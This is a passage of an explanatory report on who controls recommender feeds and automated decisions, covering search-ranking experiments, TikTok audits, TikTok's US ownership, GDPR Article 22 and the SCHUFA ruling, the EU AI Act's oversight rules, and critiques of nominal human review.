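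In the theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, because a user who leaves may lose touch with friends or the creators she follows.

### Swapping search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a field experiment that measured performative power in web search. A search engine, like a social media feed, ranks items and leaves the choice to the user. The background to the experiment was an EU competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

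The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. The extension randomly assigned each new search to a control group or one of six altered arrangements. Some swapped two of the top three ordinary results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The changes usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

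Eighty-five people used it between September 2023 and January 2024. After discarding each person's first four days and some unreliable records, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | Its share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent |
| First result moved down two places | Its share fell by 27 percentage points |
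| Second result moved down one place | It lost about 39 percent of its clicks |
| First result moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes above or beside the results | It lost about 66 percent of its clicks, compared with first place on a page without them |

The last row covers only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total.

If the outcome is whether a user clicks the first result, moving that result down one place gives a lower bound of 0.19 on Google's performative power. It is a lower bound partly because Google could make much bigger changes. The average can also hide changes that cancel out, as the group totals could in Poland.

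The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a result moved down two places. Users also tolerate only a limited decline in quality. An experiment on Bing, cited in the Commission's case, ended after a week because the results had become noticeably worse.

Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there, so people were responding partly to the result itself and not only to its position. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the user's choice and the operator's ranking both affect the outcome, and that moving results by one place can redirect almost a fifth of all clicks.

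### Do clicks show what users want?

Platforms have a good argument that the user is in charge. She watches what she prefers, and because watching takes time, her behaviour is more reliable evidence than her survey answers. A platform that predicts her choices and serves more of the same is therefore doing what she wants. Economists call the underlying idea revealed preference. It also has democratic appeal, since the alternative seems to be letting an engineer or official decide what is good for people.

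The search experiment weakens this argument. If clicks depended only on stable preferences about the results, swapping two results would not change which one people click. People who click the top result may be sensibly trusting Google to put the best one first, but then their clicks reveal trust in the ranking, and Google can't use them as independent evidence that the ranking is right.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, raise a more basic objection. In their example, a party guest eats nearly all the potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The host can't tell from the guest's eating whether he loves chips or hopes someone will take them away.

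One model divides the user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the current item, while "system 2" thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one whether or not system 2 wants to. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there.

The model uses four quantities:

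- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness"

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. If she opens the app, the expected length of her visit and her expected benefit are

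T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5, and system 2 wants 10 items on average. The platform then tries some changes:

| Feed | Items watched per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no moreishness | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest, so system 2 wants 14 items | 14 | 7 |
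| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the visit by 40 percent. The platform would see the same average for both and might judge them equally successful, although one change helped the user and the other took away most of her benefit. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes only moreishness, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

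This happens in the model even though the platform wants only to make its users happy. A platform that earns money from each extra minute people spend on it has less reason to look for the mistake. Handing the ranking to a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in, wouldn't help either if the outsider had only the same behavioural data.

In the model, moreish videos, which are hard to stop watching, may also be better videos, in which case the user's benefit can rise with moreishness up to a point. Autoplay is also more harmful with some content than with other content, just as a host who keeps refilling the chips does much more damage than one who keeps refilling a salad bowl.

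One could object that the model simply assumes system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may later say she should have read a book, but perhaps she needed the videos and feels obliged to sound regretful. The equations can't settle which preference is really hers. But if she meant to watch for ten minutes and is still watching after an hour, the extra fifty minutes are poor evidence that she had effective control of the feed, whether or not she benefited from them. A platform would learn more from asking users afterwards, or letting them set a limit beforehand, than from measuring session length.

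### "Not interested" buttons

Buttons that reject a kind of content seem to let users tell a recommender system what they want on reflection. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts on simulated Android phones.

Each account first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking videos made up 44.5 percent of the cooking account's feed, but 8.5 percent for an account that skipped every video. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 percent.

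The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data that the app sends to TikTok. Accounts with identical pasts could now behave differently, which made for a clean comparison. In a test with cooking videos, the results over the next 200 videos were:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5 percent |
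| Skipped them | 16 percent |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75 percent |

The button cut cooking videos by 84 percent, to about the level in a feed with no personalisation. In 15 further runs across the three topics, it worked significantly better than skipping in 10 and about as well in the other 5. But users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it, and many may not know it exists.

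In the last stage, some accounts stopped rejecting their topic and started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than a twin that kept rejecting them. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and those that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15.

How to judge the relapses depends on which of a person's preferences the feed should follow. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, and a feed that ignored this would be unresponsive. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment, and if her feed then fills with betting, it has followed her impulse over her earlier instruction. Relapses were less common for sports betting than for the other topics, but they occurred in both conditions.

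Real users have had worse results on YouTube. For *Does This Button Work?*, published by Mozilla in 2022, Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser extension that sent YouTube different kinds of feedback. The "Not interested" button prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. The two studies differ in platform, date and measure, so they don't prove that TikTok's button is better. Automated accounts are also more persistent than people, because they reject every video they classify as on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues warn that a statistically clear effect may still fall short of what users expect.

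Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years and found that the situation had changed considerably. Small differences in how an automated account behaved could also change the results. Personal data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may not have taken some deliberate actions into account at all.

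A more direct control would show the user what the system has inferred about her. In the experiment for *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), some participants periodically saw a news recommender's description of their preferences, and they could edit it or go back to the original. This addresses a weakness of the button, which lets a user object to one video without telling her why she got it.

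### Opting out of the personalised feed

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more control over the recommendations they see. It requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them easily. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

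These services must also assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create, such as harm to minors or to public debate. That duty covers the weights and the design, which an individual can't change. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing features including infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations.

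The option to leave a personalised feed is of little use if the app doesn't keep the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in preliminary proceedings, ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to preserve it when users reopen the app. Meta said it would appeal. Users who have to opt out at every visit are like caseworkers who have to write a new justification each time they override a score, except that the app discards the users' choice even if it was right.

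Guess and colleagues (2023) switched randomly selected, consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the personalised feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The personalised ranking evidently had a large influence on how long people stayed, and it had filtered out some posts from untrustworthy sources.

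In a later experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who moved away from it didn't shift back. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

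A chronological feed can still reflect the algorithm's influence, because earlier recommendations may have affected which accounts the user follows. Opting out gives her control over the ranking from now on, but she would also have to review the accounts she follows to undo the earlier effects.

### Editors, creators and organised users

Other people are involved besides platform managers and individual users. *Democratic Algorithms*, an ethnography by Nikolaus Poechhacker, draws on close observation of people at work to describe how a German public broadcaster developed a recommender for its online video library. Editors, engineers, metadata (the descriptions attached to each programme) and metrics all shaped the result, much as one would expect from actor-network theory.

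A public broadcaster has a duty to inform the public and offer a varied programme, and clicks don't measure whether it does. Software can optimise for variety only after someone defines it as a number. Suppose the engineers define it as the number of different categories in a list of ten recommendations. An editor who files a documentary about a closed steelworks under "history" rather than "economy" may then change who sees it, although she only meant to describe the programme. Good recommendations depend on her descriptions, but she can't tell how much they matter unless the engineers explain the model.

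Editors in such an organisation have some of the power of a commercial platform's product managers, and professional reasons to use it for something other than longer visits. But their power depends on how managers measure the recommender's success. If managers judge it only by how many people click, an editor who argues for a less popular programme will seem to be making the system worse.

Creators influence what users see because the recommender can only rank what they upload, but they also adapt to the recommender. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal Facebook documents about the effects of a 2018 change that favoured posts with many comments and reactions. One Polish political party had told the company that it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80 percent because of the change. A Polish voter who wanted positive posts then had fewer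 to choose from, and could not have restored them by choosing more carefully or changing her account settings.

An individual creator who refuses to adapt mostly loses viewers, but a group may do better. In early 2026 TikTok Shop, the app's online marketplace, told American sellers to use its paid shipping service by the end of March. The company dropped the plan in February after many sellers objected and some threatened to leave, as etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026) reports.

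Users can also coordinate to change the data that a firm learns from. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic studied groups that do this. In one strategy, members add an unusual marker to their data and pair it with the result they want, so that the model learns to associate the two.

Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of everyone else's data that contains the marker by chance. If the firm's model fits the data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least

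1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

This is a simplified version of their result that assumes the least favourable case for the group. The guarantee depends on how rare the marker is as well as on the group's size, and both matter equally. If the group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 records and the marker appears in 0.1 percent of the rest, or 99 records, most of the examples with the marker come from the group, and the formula guarantees success about 90 percent of the time. If the group supplied only 100 records, about 100 other records would contain the marker too, and the formula would guarantee almost nothing.

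Hardt and his co-authors tested such strategies by training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify skills in the résumés of freelancers. Very small groups could strongly affect the results. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied the idea to music by simulating fans who place an artist's song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. They used a recommender model that a large streaming company had released. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in the data.

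These groups had something close to effective control over one narrow outcome, since they knew what they wanted and found a way to get it. But both experiments used models that the researchers ran themselves. A real platform might notice the pattern and remove it, or might soon change its model. A political campaign or a company promoting its own products could also use the same techniques, and other users may not know it is happening.

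### Who controls TikTok's American feed?

The United States has treated control of a recommender as a question of ownership. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American business. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or use the feed for propaganda. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold another 30.1 percent, according to *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* (Leerssen, 2026).

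TikTok's US joint venture announced that it would have the final say on content moderation, "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm on US user data", and keep the algorithm in Oracle's American cloud. But ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, call this a loophole, because the licence might forbid the joint venture to change certain parts and retraining might not remove a bias built into the design. They want the company to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test the feed.

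Retraining changes what a model has learned about people, but it needn't change what the model predicts or how the software weighs the predictions. In the Twitter example, engineers could have retrained the model every day on new data and still counted a reply as 27 times as valuable as a like. The public doesn't know whether the joint venture can choose these weights. If it can, it has a good deal of control over the feed. If the licence fixes them, its engineers are closer to the data scientists who refit a scoring system but may not change its target or cut-off.

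| Part of the system | Who controls it, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Removal of videos from the candidate pool | The joint venture, through content moderation |
| Data used for retraining | The joint venture, with Oracle hosting the algorithm |
| Underlying algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the joint venture |
| Prediction targets and weights | Unknown, because the licence terms are secret |
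| Advertising and online shopping | ByteDance |

The last row matters because TikTok Shop sells products through creators' videos and livestreams. ByteDance therefore still earns money from what Americans watch and buy, which gives it a commercial interest in the feed even if it never changes the ranking. According to etailment, the head of TikTok Shop's American operations reports to ByteDance's e-commerce chief.

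In October 2026 Politico reported that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and detecting dangerous content, and still used Lark, ByteDance's messaging software. menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), which summarises the investigation, notes that Politico presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities were directly controlling recommendations or currently had access to American users' data. Continued cooperation gives people at ByteDance opportunities to influence the feed, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

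The American government has had to decide what ownership means under a separate law, which bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owns provides the app. In July 2026, government lawyers took the view that officials could use TikTok again. Techdirt's *bytedance* ridiculed this reading because ByteDance still has its stake and users still have the same app.

The dispute was still open in late November 2026. Leerssen writes that nobody can yet say whether the deal complies with the 2024 law, because the company hasn't disclosed key details, and that its effect on actual policies needs much more study. On 18 November, Germany and Austria announced a similar plan to buy TikTok's European business. TikTok called the plan "nonsense". A US House committee has scheduled a public round table with TikTok for 15 December on possible Chinese influence over the algorithm, according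 to a Kommersant report based on the American news site *The Information*. TikTok pulled out of a similar event in August.

Researchers could answer part of the question without the licence by running an audit. They could copy accounts as Kaplan and colleagues did, give them identical histories, and compare how often each feed shows videos that criticise or praise the Chinese government. They would need a comparison from before the sale or from another country to interpret the result. Even if they found a clear difference, they wouldn't know who had caused it. It could come from what users watched, what moderators removed, or a weight that engineers set and neither users nor moderators can see.

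## Legal tests of human involvement and who is held responsible

A person's rights can depend on whether a human or software made a decision about them. In the European Union, if software alone refuses someone a loan, that person may be entitled to an explanation and a human review. If a bank employee signed the refusal, those rights may not apply. Courts and regulators therefore have to work out when a signature reflects a real human decision.

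### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

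The word "solely" suggests that an organization could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. European regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that Green quotes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needed the competence and authority to change the result.

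The most important ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. New York's child welfare agency similarly says that its staff, not its algorithms, make the decisions.

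The court worked through three conditions, all of which have to hold for Article 22 to apply:

1. **There is a decision.** The regulation doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. **It rests solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the court described it as automated.
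3. **It significantly affects the person.** According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

The score was therefore itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked for automation in how the score was produced, not in how the bank handled the application. A loan officer may have had full authority to approve the loan, but she acted only after the score had been produced, which was the stage that mattered to the court.

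The court's main reason was that the opposite reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know that logic. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency and not just on the lender. An agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that national law supplied one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

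The agency and the bank share control over who is refused a loan. The agency chooses the data and the weights, while the bank chooses its cut-off and how strictly to apply it. Suppose the agency sells the same scores to two banks, and one refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score while the other refuses 40. On the court's reasoning, the score is probably a decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's, although the agency did the same work for both. The ruling puts a duty on the agency, which can explain the score.

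Careful loan officers might have reached the same 98 refusals on their own, as is possible with any high acceptance rate. But if a court wrongly treats their work as automated, applicants get protection they didn't strictly need, which is a less serious mistake than treating automated refusals as human decisions.

### Reviewers inside the same organisation

In the SCHUFA case, a separate agency calculated the score, and the lender lacked information. A job centre that both calculates a score and acts on it can't claim the same excuse. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the ruling broadly, to mean that a decision can count as automated whenever an earlier automated result was decisive, even if the responsible official had real power to decide otherwise.

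Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The country's employment service had an algorithm that rated job seekers' prospects, but its advisers made the final decision. The court held that the rating could fall under Article 22 if it largely determined what advisers did, and sent the case back for findings on that point. Poland's labour ministry would have had difficulty with the same question, because its caseworkers at first changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles.

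In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The fine was almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the company has appealed.

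Uber's process suspended drivers with low customer ratings or suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Thousands of passengers gave the ratings, but Uber decided how low a rating had to be for a driver to lose his account. Uber therefore more plausibly controlled the outcome than the passengers or the software did.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

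Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The provision has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The new law is more permissive in other ways. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British public services, points out that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the organisation's duties if the decision is solely automated.

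The act doesn't define "meaningful". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, March 2026 draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks for a reviewer who has real authority, understands the output and can override it, and rubber-stamping doesn't count. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Ministers can also declare, with parliament's approval, that a particular kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. This could produce clear rules, but it also gives the government influence over whether its own departments pass the test, including when they use disputed tools such as the Home Office's IPIC.

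The test for the intelligence services is much weaker and requires only what this report calls formal authority. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. A reviewer who clicks "accept" on every file without opening any would meet this test, because she had the opportunity to reject them.

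The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that employers often don't recognise when their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on such decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their software as decision support. Thirty employers can't show how common this is nationally, but the finding is a good reason not to accept a deployer's description without checking it.

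The draft guidance may also cover recommender systems. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the guidance's examples of decisions that affect behaviour include a recommendation that nudges teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. If the decision is the choice of what to show, the teenager's click comes too late to count as human involvement in it. In the SCHUFA case, a loan officer's refusal came too late for a similar reason.

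### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system and the arrangements for human review. Article 14 requires providers (roughly what this report calls vendors) to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Among other things, overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

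Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It mentions no other bias, including people's tendency to distrust good algorithms. They suspect that lawmakers would rather have a person wrongly override an algorithm than wrongly defer to it. A provider might therefore encourage too many overrides, and the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

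The duty to address automation bias falls only on the vendor, although the deployer can also reduce the bias. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and how managers treat reviewers who disagree with the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should still cover the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. Otherwise, a vendor could comply by adding a warning to the manual, and a manager could still give a reviewer 60 files a day.

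Proving a breach would be hard. A single wrong acceptance can't show bias, since a careful reviewer also makes mistakes, and an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think experts will have to examine the working conditions instead. They could check, for example, when a reviewer opened and approved each file. If she approved 40 files in four minutes, they could tell from the times alone that she didn't read them.

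Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare a reviewer's decision with. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a vendor of hiring software considers a result fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably consider a difference of one person fair. EU discrimination law doesn't require her to apply the vendor's threshold.

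Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and a vendor may assess its own system as not high-risk in certain cases, such as when it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exception leaves a gap because it assumes that the review will work, even though Article 14 recognizes the risk of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Even then, complying with Article 14 won't settle whether a decision was automated under Article 22, because a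 well-trained reviewer with a well-designed screen may still defer to the score.

### American rules that require a person

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show it to judges if it isn't allowed to do that.

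More recent rules cover particular kinds of decision. Since July 2026, a medical director has had to review each denial individually before an Arizona health insurer can reject a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This would prevent an insurer from denying a claim based only on a forecast from a tool such as nH Predict.

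Without such a rule, a doctor's signature may reflect very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Arizona's rule sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to decide how brief a review can be and still count.

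In 2026, California limited employers' ability to fire people based on AI output alone. A ban on relying only on software doesn't specify how much a manager has to do, and Europe has had the same problem with the word "solely". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have required a human reviewer to gather and examine other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone.

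California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest tests of human involvement. Businesses must comply with the regulations' rules on automated decisions from January 2027. The table compares California's test with the others.

| Rule | What makes the human part real | What a nominal reviewer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | The decision-maker doesn't draw strongly on the score | Reject a few cases at random to lower the agreement rate |
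| UK, general test | Meaningful involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Depends on the final guidance |
| UK, intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Accept everything unread |
| Arizona, medical claims | Individual review and independent medical judgement | Skim the file and sign |
| California, privacy rules | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Meet all three conditions under a manager who punishes overrides |

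The better tests cover authority and knowledge, which correspond to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. None of them deals well with practical freedom. A regulator could test for it by asking employers about workloads, performance targets and the consequences of past overrides, which they usually have on record.

### Mobley v. Workday

The American case closest to SCHUFA concerns who counts as an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, although the jobs were at other companies.

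American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California let Mobley's claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday was liable. The company denies discriminating and says that its customers control their hiring decisions.

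The dispute depends partly on how much the vendor's software adds to the employer's instructions. If an employer tells a spreadsheet to hide every applicant without a nursing licence, the employer alone has made the rule. If software instead learns from past hires which applicants to recommend, the employer may not know what the rule is. The vendor is then in a better position to test it for discrimination, and can correct it for many employers at once. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so even a small flaw in its recommendations could affect more people than any one recruiter's prejudice.

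Agency law can make a vendor liable without excusing its customer, because an employer that delegates screening still has its own duty not to discriminate. This is an advantage over trying to identify a single decision-maker.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These laws all assume that a real human decision is worth having. Green disputes that assumption for government algorithms. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require involvement to be meaningful. His argument can be set out like this:

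1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition still reassures the public, and it lets officials and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Human oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed systems and shift blame without preventing the harm.

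The *Loomis* ruling supports the first premise, since the court answered doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness by pointing to the judge's discretion. The second premise leaves out other reasons for involving a person. For example, a claimant may want to explain herself to someone even if doing so doesn't change the result. But her wish to be heard is a poor reason for a government to use a tool it wouldn't otherwise trust.

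The third premise has a lot of support in the research on deference, though it is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but he doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem, because of the difficulty Bainbridge described.

Green supports the fourth premise mostly with examples rather than measurements. In one, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined staff. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detective over whether the police used it. The case shows that blame can shift to people with less say over the software's use. Showing that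 oversight rules cause governments to adopt worse software would require a comparison with places that have no such rules.

Green also argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't make an unjust system just, and that their good work might make the system harder to oppose. If a city uses facial recognition to watch one community, correcting every false match would leave the surveillance in place.

### Approval before use

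Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, then consider how far the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
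| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. An elected body, or the public through a consultation, would then review the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

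This applies scrutiny where the target, the data and the cut-off are chosen. But councillors too could become overseers in name only, because they have little time and would rely on a report written by the agency that wants the software. Approval also needs to cover later changes, such as the Polish labour ministry's 2015 revision of its formula.

Human review of individual cases is still useful because the people who approve a system can't anticipate every case, but only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. The testing Green demands would show whether they do. He doesn't want agencies simply to remove people from the process, and his proposal works better as a condition for using human review than as a replacement for it.

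### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the light had misled them.

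A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision and its failure to address drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. It was fair to hold her responsible for what she did wrong. The crumple zone is the blame she received beyond what she deserved, and people may reasonably disagree about how much that was.

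A caseworker who accepts a false score risks the same treatment. Before an employer blames her, it should ask whether she could see the false reports behind the score, had time to look at them, and could have rejected the score without trouble. If the answer to any of these is no, the person who arranged her work should explain why.

### Many hands

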